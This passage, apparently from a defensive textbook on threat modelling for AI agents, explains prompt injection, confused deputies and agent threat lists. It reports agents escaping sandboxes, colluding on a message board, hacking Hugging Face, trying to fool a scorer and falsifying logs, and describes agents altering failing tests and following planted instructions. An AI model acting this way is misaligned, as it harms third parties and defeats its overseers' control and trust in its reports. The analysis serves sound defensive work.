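# Threat modelling for AI agents: adversarial scenarios and the assurance requirements drawn from them

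## What threat modelling and assurance mean for an AI agent

Threat modelling is the structured search for ways an adversary could make a system cause harm. The practice comes from software security. Engineers describe a system, often with a diagram, and work out how an attacker could abuse each part of it, ideally while the design is still easy to change. Assurance is the accompanying evidence and argument that give people reason to believe the protections work.

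An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, over several steps, towards a goal. For example, a coding agent edits files and runs tests, while an office agent reads email, looks up records and sends replies. The model is usually a large language model, a program that continues text. In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an agent system as anything with at least one generative model and "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools. It adds that organisations can run such systems with little or no human oversight.

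### From instruction to action and back

OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI, which runs on the user's own computer, has the usual design. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, described its working cycle:

1. The user types a request. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, builds a longer text from it, the prompt. This also holds standing instructions, descriptions of the tools and facts such as the current folder.
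2. The prompt becomes a sequence of tokens, whole numbers that stand for pieces of text, and the model produces further tokens in response.
3. Those tokens amount either to a final answer or to a request for a tool call, for instance to run a command that lists files.
4. The harness runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer.

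If the agent makes a plan, that plan is also text, and Codex gives the model a tool for writing and updating it. One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Each new prompt normally contains the whole previous prompt, so a web page the agent opened at the third step is still in the model's input at the thirtieth, unless the harness has compressed the conversation to save space. The model outputs only text, and ordinary code turns some of that text into actions, such as editing a file or moving money from a bank account.

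The owner's rules, the user's request and whatever a stranger wrote on a web page the agent reads all reach the model in a single sequence of tokens. Developers label the parts with roles. In Codex, system text ranks above developer text, which ranks above user text. These labels help, but according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) they "do not create a hard security boundary".

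Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined models' internal states to find out how much role labels matter. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role labels and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal state which label a passage carried. Only the labels differed, so the classifier could learn nothing else. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening in the model gpt-oss-20b. With correct labels, passages of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning. They scored 83% with no labels and 85% when the entire conversation was labelled as the user's words, so the style of the text outweighed its label. One conversation is weak evidence, but Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in other models. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate also rose with role confusion, from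 2% where the classifier measured the least to 70% where it measured the most.

SQL injection is a similar problem in older software. An attacker types database commands into a field meant for data, such as a name. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never treats the field's contents as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in December 2025 that language models have no equivalent. He gave the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may comply, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Researchers train models to favour the real instructions, but David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent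 these attacks.

### A small example and the basic terms

Suppose a firm lets an agent read its incoming email, look up customer records and send replies. An outsider emails the firm's public address and includes an instruction for the agent to forward the customer list. If the agent obeys, the outsider has hijacked it, meaning that it pursues the attacker's goal instead of its user's. Hijacking an agent through content it reads is called indirect prompt injection.

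| Term | Meaning | In the firm's case |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Something that could happen and would do harm | The customer list reaches an outsider |
| Vulnerability | A weakness that lets it happen | The model may follow text in an email, and the sending tool accepts any address |
| Attack | A deliberate attempt to exploit a weakness | The email with the planted line |
| Threat scenario | A concrete account of who attacks, where they enter, what the agent then does and what is lost | A competitor emails the public address; the agent opens the message, fetches the list and sends it; the firm loses its customers' data |
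| Safeguard | Any measure that prevents, limits or detects an attack | Code outside the model that refuses any address not on a list |
| Residual risk | The risk that remains once the safeguards are in place | The attacker may control a mailbox that is on the list |

The meaning of "threat" varies. Some security specialists use it to mean the attacker, according to Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling*. NIST's glossary defines a *cyber threat* as any circumstance or event that could do harm through an information system, so the term covers accidents. It defines a *threat scenario* as a set of events, tied to one or more sources and partly ordered in time. Security standards generally call a safeguard a control.

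The safeguard in the table prevents the model from sending the list to a stranger's address, but a malicious email can still mislead the model. David C recommends fixed rules like this, which constrain what the system can do, over relying on keeping malicious text away from the model. He also advises organisations to treat prompt injection as a permanent residual risk. If a firm cannot tolerate that risk, the task may be unsuitable for a language model.

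### Four questions

Most current threat modelling methods follow four questions, which the security consultant Adam Shostack refined between 2006 and 2014. *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) explains why their exact wording matters.

To answer "What are we working on?", a team needs a shared picture of the system, in whatever form suits them. For the email agent, that picture includes its tools, its permissions and everyone who can get text into its prompt. Shostack dislikes the variant "What are we building?" because it leads teams to reopen everything that already exists. "What can go wrong?" is deliberately free of jargon, so that executives and engineers can both answer it. In answer to "What are we going to do about it?", a team may reduce a risk, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it. For example, the firm might decide that an agent answering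 email does not need the full customer list.

The last question is "Did we do a good job?" The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* uses "good enough" instead of "good", which Shostack thinks is useful for beginners but a distraction from the long view. His own checks include whether the team found threats, filed bugs and fixed them, and whether penetration tests and incident reports turn up fewer problems over the years. The question matters more than usual for an agent, because a team can find the right threat and install a sensible safeguard, and still not know whether the safeguard holds against someone who keeps trying to get past it.

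### The confused deputy

Security engineers encountered the central weakness of agents long before language models existed. *The Confused Deputy (or why capabilities might have been invented)* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The operators had given the compiler permission to write to a system directory, where it recorded usage statistics. That directory also held the company's billing file. When one customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, the operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there, and debugging text replaced the billing records.

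Hardy could find no faulty line in the compiler. It had authority from both the customer who ran it and the operators who installed it, but no way to specify which authority it was using for a given request. This made it a confused deputy, a trusted program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. The engineers first added a way for programs to "switch hats", but some programs soon needed more than two hats. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, objects that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. A customer would then have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and an ordinary customer would have none for the billing file.

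An agent is in the same position as Hardy's compiler, but with more parties involved. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that the component that chooses an action, the person who asked for the task, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be different. An inbox that the agent has permission to read is also a channel through which strangers can send it text. Hardy's compiler had separate code for statistics and for debugging, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. A model generates a tool call from the whole prompt at once, and nothing in the call reliably records which sentence led to it. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, because engineers can fix the fault in classical software but can only make it rarer and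 less harmful in language models.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, only for cases where the agent's authenticated user lacks a permission that the agent has. For example, an employee who is not allowed to open the personnel database asks the agent for everyone's salary, and the agent, which can open it, answers. Hardy's wider definition covers both this case and the outsider's email to the firm, which the narrower definition excludes.

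Common software for building agents makes it easy to leave tool calls unchecked. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined the public code of three toolkits: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer decide which tools an agent has, but by default none of them checks the values in a call against a policy before running it. In a demonstration with a simulated merchant, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain's standard code a call that redirected the merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, and the code carried it out. Developers who know the check is missing can add it themselves.

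### Two kinds of requirement

A functional requirement states what a system must do or must never do. For an email agent, it could state that the agent cannot send data to unlisted addresses. An assurance requirement states what evidence must show that the functional requirement holds, who must produce that evidence, and how. For the email agent, it could require an independent tester to show that the restriction holds under adaptive attack, and to show this again after each model change. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the attack with knowledge of the safeguards and revises it after each failure.

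The security field has long distinguished between how strong a mechanism is and how much confidence people can place in it. NIST draws this contrast in its summary of *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue that US federal agencies must use. The catalogue explains assurance as "grounds for confidence" that the chosen controls are effective.

Mellafe Zuvic's own safeguard, ScopeGate, shows why the second kind of requirement must be stated. ScopeGate is a small program between the model and its tools. It checks every proposed call against lists and spending limits that the operator wrote and the model cannot alter, and it refuses any call that does not match. The rule against payments above the limit was sound on paper, but a set of 48 hostile test calls exposed a fault in an early version, which let a payment through if the amount was the special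 value that computers use for "not a number". After the repair, none of the 48 got through. Mellafe Zuvic then had another model, GLM-5.2, attack the program for 40 rounds and told it the reason for each refusal. All 29 of its unauthorised attempts failed. He describes the result as evidence that ScopeGate withstood this attacker over this budget, "not a universal proof".

That test would do well on the adaptiveness part of the email agent's assurance requirement but fail the independence part, because the safeguard's designer also ran the test. Repeating the test after each model change matters less for ScopeGate than for most safeguards, because no model takes part in ScopeGate's decisions. It matters more when the safeguard consists of training the model to ignore suspicious text, because a new version of the model is in effect a new safeguard, and the old test results no longer apply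 to it.

### Robustness and controllability

Attacks on agents can damage robustness and controllability, two properties that people easily confuse. Robustness is the degree to which a system keeps doing its intended task under faulty or hostile conditions. Controllability is the degree to which authorised people can limit, correct, stop and reverse what a system does. Testers can try to measure both, and a system can have either without the other.

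Mellafe Zuvic provides a case of control without robustness. He built a replica of a WhatsApp payment agent, ran it on two inexpensive models, GLM-4.5-Air and GPT-4o-mini, and exposed it to a subtle fraudulent business message. Both models attempted the unauthorised payout in ten trials out of ten, so the agent showed no resistance to this attack, but ScopeGate enforced the operator's limit and blocked every attempt. The payments were simulated, and the trials tested only the power to limit the agent. They do not show whether anyone could have stopped it midway or undone a completed payment.

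An agent can also behave robustly when its owners have no way to stop it or undo its work. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, describes an organisation that gives an agent broad write access to its computers so that it can install security patches. A malicious insider asks the agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it installs the patch and deletes the logs. Suppose instead that the agent ignores the request about the logs and installs the patch on every machine, as its owners intended. That is robust behaviour, but if the patch turns out to be defective halfway through, and the organisation has no means of interrupting the run or restoring the earlier version, its staff can only watch the fault spread. The guidance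 recommends live monitoring with the power to interrupt, human approval for decisions, and reversibility once a task is over. Progress on reversibility in practice was unclear enough in January 2026 that NIST asked developers and researchers to report on the use of "undoes, rollbacks, or negations" for an agent's unwanted actions.

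## Describing the agent and its possible adversaries

A software company might use an agent to fix faults in its product. Anyone can file a bug report on the company's public website. The agent reads each report, searches the company's private code repository for the cause and edits the code. To build and test the product, it installs packages, which are ready-made software that other people publish. It also calls a tool server, a program that offers tools to agents, often through a common interface called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An outside firm runs this server, which looks up error messages in a database of known faults. The agent keeps notes in a memory that it reads at the start of later jobs. It deploys a fix to customers only after an engineer has reviewed and approved it.

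### Drawing up the model

The team starts by listing the assets, meaning anything it would hurt to lose. The source code and repository passwords are obvious ones. The integrity of each release may matter more than the secrecy of the code, because customers run whatever the company deploys. The list also includes the agent's memory, which later jobs depend on, and its activity logs, which investigators need.

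The team next describes the agent's delegated authority. The maintenance agent can change any file in the repository, run a package's installation code on the build machine, query the tool server, write to memory and, after approval, deploy. For each permission, the team records who granted it, for which task and for how long. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) recommends giving an agent short-lived permissions for one task instead of all the privileges of the person who delegated the task. Under that rule, an agent repairing the payment module would have no access to the login module.

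The team then traces the data flows. A bug report from the website enters the prompt along with code from the repository. Error messages, which may contain fragments of that code, go to the tool server, which sends back answers. Some of the prompt goes into memory and returns in a later job. The engineer who approves the finished change also receives the agent's summary of it, and so relies partly on text that the agent wrote.

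The team marks these flows' entry points, where an adversary can put in text or code, and their trust boundaries, where data or authority passes between parts the company trusts to different degrees. *Threat modeling agentic AI* (Schneider, 2026) sorts an agent's attack surface into five zones, which Schneider developed while reviewing companies' agent systems. The zones apply to the maintenance agent as follows.

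| Zone | In the maintenance agent | Entry points | Trust boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Bug reports, code, tool descriptions | A stranger's report or an attached log | From the public website into the prompt |
| Planning | The model's choice of cause, fix and next tool | Text that arrives through the other zones | Between the company's instructions and everyone else's text, with nothing to enforce it |
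| Tools | Repository, package installer, tool server, deployment | A package's code; the tool server's answers | From the build machine to the internet; from the engineer's approval to customers |
| Memory | Notes from earlier jobs | Any outside text that the agent copies into a note | From one job to the next |
| Other agents | Copies of the agent, if the company runs several at once | Shared notes and shared package storage | From one copy's job to another's |

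Schneider uses the zones to trace an attack from where it enters to where it does harm, rather than as a list of threats. Suppose a bug report claims that installing a certain package fixes a fault. The claim enters through the inputs and influences the plan, and the agent installs the package. It then saves a note recommending the same fix, and another copy of the agent follows the note a week later. A team that examined each zone separately could easily miss the connection. Teams can turn the worst of these paths into attack trees, which are diagrams that break an attacker's goal into steps.

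### Boundaries that move while the agent runs

In most software, a trust boundary stays where the programmers put it until they release a new version. The maintenance agent's boundaries can shift several times within one job:

1. At the start, the prompt holds the company's instructions and some old notes.
2. The agent opens a bug report. A stranger's text now sits beside the instructions and may influence every later tool call.
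3. The agent installs a package, and code by an author whom nobody at the company knows runs on the build machine with that machine's access.
4. While searching the repository, the agent comes across a password that an engineer left in a settings file. Nobody delegated that authority, but the agent can now use it.
5. The agent saves a note. The next job begins with text that looks like the company's own and may have come from the stranger.

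A design diagram usually shows the agent only at the start of a run. The team therefore has to redraw it for later stages, or at least check before each powerful tool call what the prompt already contains and what the agent has gained since it started. Some changes also happen outside the company. The operator of the tool server can rewrite its tool descriptions overnight, and the agent will read the new ones the next morning.

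### Two checks on a whole session

Two popular checks look at everything an agent can do within one session, because the danger often lies in a combination of abilities. Simon Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection, coined the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. Together these let a stranger use text to instruct the agent to fetch a secret and send it out. Schneider applies the check to every type of session a system runs. If a session has all three, he advises changing the design to remove one, even if the safeguards on individual steps look good.

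The maintenance agent has all three: it reads private code, it reads strangers' bug reports, and it can send data out through the tool server or a package download. The company could split the work between two separate sessions. The first would read the report and pass on only fixed fields, such as the product version and an error code. The second would open the repository and make the repair. It would have no access to the tool server and could download packages only from an internal store that staff had checked. The split would lose some information, because the useful part of a bug report is often a paragraph of free text that no fixed field can hold.

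Sabotage falls outside the trifecta because it needs no outward channel. For example, an attacker might use a bug report to persuade the agent to weaken the product's login check, and the company would then deliver the flaw to its own customers. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", published in October 2025, covers this case by widening the third ability to include changing the state of a system. Under the rule, an unsupervised agent may have at most two of these abilities in a session: processing untrustworthy inputs, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing state or communicating externally. If an agent needs all three, its actions must be approved by a human or pass some other reliable check.

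The maintenance agent needs all three for its job, so the rule calls for supervision. The engineer's approval provides only some of it, because it covers only deployments. The agent queries the tool server and installs packages long before that, so a secret could leave the company before the engineer has anything to review. Approval also becomes less reliable as the number of requests grows. Gekker and colleagues warn that people who must authorise many actions they did not initiate will tire and start to rubber-stamp them.

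The Rule of Two also allows some harmful pairs of abilities. Suppose the session that reads bug reports has no private data but can close reports as duplicates. It passes because it has only two of the three abilities, yet a stranger could use it to close a genuine warning about a security hole. Both checks also assess each session separately, so the note from the stranger's report counts as trusted in the next job unless somebody has labelled where it came from. Both also rely on the design diagram, so an agent passes if the diagram shows no route to the internet, even if the agent could find one.

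### Adversaries by what they can read, write and repeat

When choosing and testing safeguards, it helps to know what each adversary can see, what they can put into the system, and how often they can try again after a failure. These details are more useful for this purpose than motives such as crime or espionage, which security teams often use to describe attackers.

| Adversary | Can read | Can write | Can repeat |
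|---|---|---|---|
| Author of outside content | The public website, including the agent's replies | Bug reports and attachments | As often as the website accepts reports, under new names |
| User who gives the agent tasks | The agent's answers | Requests | Freely, learning from each refusal |
| Insider who runs or approves the agent | Instructions, logs, perhaps passwords | Permissions, memory, approvals | Freely, but under their own name |
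| Supplier | Whatever the agent sends to the tool server; whatever a package can reach | Package code, tool descriptions, the model itself | With every update, to all customers at once |
| Another agent | Shared memory and storage | Notes, files and messages | At machine speed |
| The agent itself | Everything in its prompt and everything its tools can open | Everything its tools can change, including its own notes | At every step and in every copy |

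People and programs can move between the rows. A stranger who publishes a package becomes a supplier once the agent installs it. A stranger who hijacks the agent gains most of the reach in the bottom row, so limits on the agent's own powers matter even to a team that worries only about outsiders. Gekker and colleagues add that different attackers can use the same agent for different purposes. An insider might use it to do more than one person could, or so that they can deny involvement, while a criminal group might hijack it to gain a lasting foothold.

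The differences in the last column affect testing. A safeguard that stops 99 in 100 malicious bug reports may be adequate against someone who can file one, but not against someone who can file a thousand and read the agent's replies. Other agents make this problem worse, and they are also unreliable as safeguards. Gekker and colleagues point out that agents trained on similar data probably share blind spots, so text that misleads the maintenance agent may well mislead a second agent that checks its work.

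### The case for treating the agent as a possible attacker

Listing the agent itself as an adversary is the most contested step. Gekker and colleagues, whose agenda comes mainly from the research institute RAND and the security company Irregular, want threat models for AI systems that attack the infrastructure they run on. Their definition concentrates on agents directed by an attacker, who may be a person or another AI system. In a short note, they add that most of the same work would also help against an agent that attacks its host without being directed to.

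An AI agent already works inside a company's private network, often with broad permissions, and its activity there may not look suspicious. An outside hacker has to break in and then keep sending commands, whereas an agent may be able to choose its next steps on its own. Companies can manage human insiders because they are few and work slowly, and can manage outsiders because they start with little access. Agents combine an insider's access with an outsider's scale. A threat model should also record agents' limits, such as being unable to plug in a USB device or follow someone through a locked door without human help.

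Gekker and colleagues also cite research by Irregular in which agents with harmless tasks exploited weaknesses and disabled defences when they ran into obstacles, although nobody had told them to attack anything. The paper discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, including two co-founders who hold shares in it, and that the recommendations could expand the market for the red-teaming, evaluation and auditing services the company sells. Irregular's staff also helped design the study. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring agents. RAND gave its independent reviewers the full disclosure and asked them to look for bias in the method and the recommendations.

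Threat modelling of AI as an attacker ranked fifth for cost-effectiveness and outside the top ten for importance. Another reason for caution about this ranking is that only fourteen workshop participants scored importance and only seven other experts estimated effort, so inviting a few different people could have changed the order. The argument about position does not depend on these scores, and events in July 2026 tested it.

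### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's technical account, the agents ran in sandboxes, environments meant to be isolated from the internet and the company's other systems, with certain safeguards switched off so that the results would show the models' full abilities. The agents could obtain software packages from an internal store, and on 8 July they began to reach the internet through it. Between 11 and 13 July, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

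METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what drove the agents. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, so they looked for a way to fool the automatic scorer. They soon worked out the answers, but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them, so they searched Hugging Face for clues about how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, and the answers the agents already had would have passed.

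No human attacker directed any of this, so the case belongs in the bottom row of the table of adversaries. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. In their written reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, but also expressed a wish to help their "peers". Some agents assigned work to others. The case also belongs in the row above, because for an agent that arrived late, the request to join the attack came from another agent, much as a planted instruction comes from a stranger.

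METR's findings have limits. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although METR states that nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where the text notes it. The investigators left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them. They did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its response to the incident, so the main evidence on those subjects is the company's own account.

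California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of poor security practices. A threat model written before the attack would have had to list at least the following, most of which had already happened in OpenAI's own systems.

| Entry in the threat model | What happened in July | Earliest known occurrence |
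|---|---|---|
| An agent that attacks without an attacker behind it | About 700 agents joined the break-in | 8 May: an agent with an impossible task tried to get out through the package store |
| The package store as a channel between agents | About 1,200 agents used the message board | 12 May: an agent left a note asking others for a file |
| The package store as a way out to the internet | Agents reached Hugging Face | 26 May |
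| Other companies as victims | Hugging Face lost code and credentials | 13 May: an agent used a Hugging Face user's exposed credential |
| The logs as a target | About 7% of the transcripts METR studied contained falsified tool calls, all apparently small tests | During the incident |

Investigators reconstructed some of these dates afterwards, so the table does not show what OpenAI's staff knew at the time. But OpenAI reports that an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access around 26 May. On 27 June a monitoring alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using the store as a message board and a route into the network, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the store. They took it offline, closed the weaknesses they had found and restricted the requests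 agents could send it. The cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day. OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in only on 20 July, three days after it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

OpenAI says that its controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time, that the agents used previously unknown flaws, and that this was the first known case of a group of agents attacking without authorisation. It concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response. Its spokesman told the Associated Press that the lawsuit singles the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That reply makes it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen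 the general threat. The court has yet to rule on whether OpenAI's precautions were legally inadequate.

In threat-modelling terms, California's claim is weakest for the period before May 2026, when the idea had been published but OpenAI reports no such events in its own systems. The claim is strong by 7 July, because agents had already escaped through the package store and nobody needed to predict the particular flaw to foresee another escape. The repairs closed known vulnerabilities, but an agent could still use the store to leave its sandbox if a person or an agent found another one.

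The maintenance agent also installs packages, and if the company runs several copies, they may share a store. Its closest equivalent to an impossible test is a bug it cannot fix. The company should therefore ask what the agent might do after many failed attempts. It might alter the failing test, use the password it found in the settings file, or look for the answer in another company's systems. The comparison has limits, since the model behind most of the July activity was a research prototype trained for persistence and run without the safeguards OpenAI applies to its products. METR thinks one of those safeguards, the filters for hacking activity, would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. A company that relies on such filters should list them in its threat model and note who can switch them off.

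## Finding threats with category lists

The maintenance team has a diagram and a table of adversaries but still has to work out what could go wrong. Many teams do this with a category list, which is a short, fixed set of kinds of harm. They check each kind against each part of the diagram, so the result depends less on what they happen to think of.

### STRIDE on two data flows

The best-known list is STRIDE, which Microsoft developed. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*, explain its six categories:

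- **Spoofing:** a person or program successfully poses as another.
- **Tampering:** an attacker changes data or software without the right to do so.
- **Repudiation:** a user can deny having done something.
- **Information disclosure:** an attacker obtains private information.
- **Denial of service:** an attacker makes a resource unavailable to its intended users.
- **Elevation of privilege:** an attacker gains access to resources that the system normally protects.

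The analyst draws the system as a data flow diagram and uses a standard chart to see which threat categories apply to each kind of element. The analyst checks outside parties for spoofing and repudiation, data flows and data stores for tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, and processes, such as the agent itself, for all six STRIDE categories. The STRIDE handbook has a checklist of concrete threats for each pairing of element and category. The analyst drops the threats that the system's stated assumptions rule out and writes up the rest.

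In a variant, STRIDE per interaction, the analyst considers the sender, the flow and the receiver together. Applied to two of the maintenance agent's flows, it could produce these entries:

| Category | Bug report, from the public website to the agent | Error lookup, between the agent and the tool server |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | A stranger files a report in a known customer's name | Another program poses as the tool server |
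| Tampering | Someone edits a stored report before the agent reads it | Someone alters the server's answer on its way back |
| Repudiation | The reporter denies having sent the report | The server's operator denies having sent a harmful answer |
| Information disclosure | The agent's public reply quotes private code | An error message carries a password to the outside firm |
| Denial of service | Thousands of reports use up the agent's budget | The server stops answering and the agent keeps retrying |
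| Elevation of privilege | Text in the report steers the agent's access to the repository | Text in the answer leads the agent to run a command on the build machine |

An analyst will easily fill in the last row if they have read about prompt injection. Otherwise they may well leave it blank, because both flows carry only text and neither sender logs in to anything.

### When every component works as designed

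Suppose a registered user reports that the product locks people out after five wrong passwords, and asks for the limit to be removed. The agent finds the code, removes the limit and runs the tests, which pass. The engineer reads a sensible summary and approves the change. The user can now keep guessing other people's passwords without being locked out, which was the purpose of the request.

An analyst who applied all six categories literally could find nothing at the time of the attack. The user wrote under their own name, nobody altered the report on its way, and the website logged it. No secret leaked and no service stopped. The agent had permission to edit that file, and the engineer had permission to deploy it. Critics of STRIDE have cases like this in mind. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, accepts STRIDE as a starting point but argues that it handles autonomous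 behaviour poorly and leaves out interaction among agents. Narajala and Narayan (2025), in *Securing Agentic AI*, describe attacks that chain individually harmless operations into an outcome nobody authorised.

A defender of STRIDE would reply that this analyst read the categories too narrowly. The report arrived unaltered, but a stranger's text changed the agent's plan and then the product without authorization, which is tampering. It is also elevation of privilege, because someone with no access to the repository in effect edited it, much as Hardy's customer overwrote the billing file. Narajala and Narayan's work supports this reply. They call for a new approach to agents, yet they classify all nine of their threats under STRIDE categories, with manipulated reasoning as tampering and chained operations as elevation of privilege.

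The reply is convincing about which category such attacks belong to, but less convincing about whether analysts would find them. If all attacker-written text counts as tampering, the category applies to almost every flow into an agent, and the analyst needs another way to identify the dangerous ones. The category also helps little when there is no attacker-written text. An agent that cannot fix a bug might delete the failing test, which it has permission to do. The team will record that as tampering only if it has already listed the agent as an adversary.

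*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a small practical test of three AI-aware methods on one company's system, which reads customers' emails and attachments and writes market reports with the help of language models. The researchers compared the results with an older OWASP list, the Top 10 for LLM Applications, of which nine categories were relevant. The STRIDE-based method covered three of the nine, and the other two methods covered four each. The extra category was prompt injection, which the researchers did not credit to the STRIDE-based method even though strangers' emails were the system's main input.

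That result partly reflects the researchers' decision to assign a category only when the match was clear. The STRIDE-based method did list "evasion", in which an attacker manipulates outside input to change a model's behaviour, and a more generous reader might have counted it. A more serious problem is that none of the three methods found excessive agency, which means giving a model more power or independence than is safe and is the category closest to the lockout example. The study covers a single system, and the seven developers who rated the methods had read a report on them but had not used them. One developer still called prompt injection "a real eye-opener", which suggests that a list can teach a team something even when its coverage is poor.

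### Lists made for agents

Since early 2025, several groups have published lists specifically for agents. They differ mainly in what they sort threats by.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, first published a taxonomy of agentic threats and mitigations in February 2025. In December it published a shorter list of the most critical risks, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP (2025) says it developed with more than 100 experts. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario introduce the ten risks in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. The examples in the right-hand column apply them to the maintenance agent.

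| Risk | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Hostile text redirects the agent | A bug report tells the agent to copy out a password |
| Tool misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool destructively | It deletes source files while tidying the repository |
| Identity and privilege abuse | Credentials let the agent act beyond its intended scope | It uses a password it found in a settings file |
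| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An attacker poisons a component that the agent loads as it runs | A tool description contains a hidden instruction |
| Unexpected code execution | Ordinary language leads to the running of hostile code | The agent runs a command from an attached log |
| Memory and context poisoning | Planted information changes later behaviour | A saved note recommends a harmful package |
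| Insecure inter-agent communication | Forged messages misdirect other agents | A note falsely claims to come from another copy |
| Cascading failures | A false signal spreads through automated steps and does more harm at each | One wrong diagnosis leads several copies to "repair" sound code |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | A confident explanation persuades a person to approve harm | The engineer approves a change because of its summary |
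| Rogue agents | The agent acts on its own course or conceals what it does | It alters a failing test and reports success |

The Top 10 mixes causes, methods and results, so one attack can fit several categories. For example, a bug report that gets a harmful package into the agent's notes is a goal hijack, a supply chain problem and memory poisoning. The overlap matters little if the team uses the list to prompt discussion, but it makes a count of "risks covered" almost meaningless. Sotiropoulos and colleagues name a real case for six of the ten categories, but none for privilege abuse, communication between agents, cascading failures or the exploitation of human trust.

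MAESTRO, which Huang published through the Cloud Security Alliance, sorts threats by layer of technology. Its seven layers are foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem. The evaluation layer is a useful addition because it covers attacks on the evidence itself, such as rigged test sets and monitoring tools that hide what an agent did. The ecosystem layer is less tidy because it groups goal manipulation and tool misuse, which the maintenance team should worry about most, with false reviews in agent marketplaces. Denial of service appears in at least four layers.

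ATFAA, by Narajala and Narayan, sorts by the aspect of the agent's operation that an attacker exploits. It places nine threats in five domains:

- **Cognitive architecture:** hijacked reasoning, and corruption or gradual drift of the agent's goals.
- **Temporal persistence:** poisoned knowledge or memory, including loops in which the agent cites its own false notes as evidence.
- **Operational execution:** unauthorised actions, and inputs that exhaust computing resources.
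- **Trust boundaries:** false identities, and abuse of people's trust in the agent.
- **Governance:** floods of alerts that overwhelm reviewers, and attacks that hide who did what.

A companion framework, SHIELD, pairs these threats with six kinds of safeguard: segmentation, heuristic monitoring, integrity verification, escalation control, logs that nobody can alter, and decentralised oversight. Narajala and Narayan consulted seven experts but describe the work as mainly theoretical. Their risk ratings need careful reading because, for example, they rate the likelihood of trust manipulation "very high" on a scale whose top level is "high".

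*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) takes a more modest approach, keeping the six STRIDE categories and adding an A for attacks specific to AI agents, such as prompt injection, poisoned context and unsafe use of tools. The extra category reminds analysts that such attacks exist, but it groups very different attacks together, while the original six each describe a particular kind of harm.

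MITRE ATLAS, a public knowledge base run by the US non-profit MITRE, starts from the attacker's behaviour and groups techniques, such as prompt injection, under tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each stage. It is more useful for adding detail to a scenario than for checking that a diagram is complete, because a technique usually enters such a catalogue after someone has used or demonstrated it. In April 2025, Narajala and Narayan criticised ATLAS for leaning towards attacks on conventional machine learning. MITRE keeps revising ATLAS, so that criticism may no longer hold, and a team should record which release it used.

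The lockout report would land in a different place in each list:

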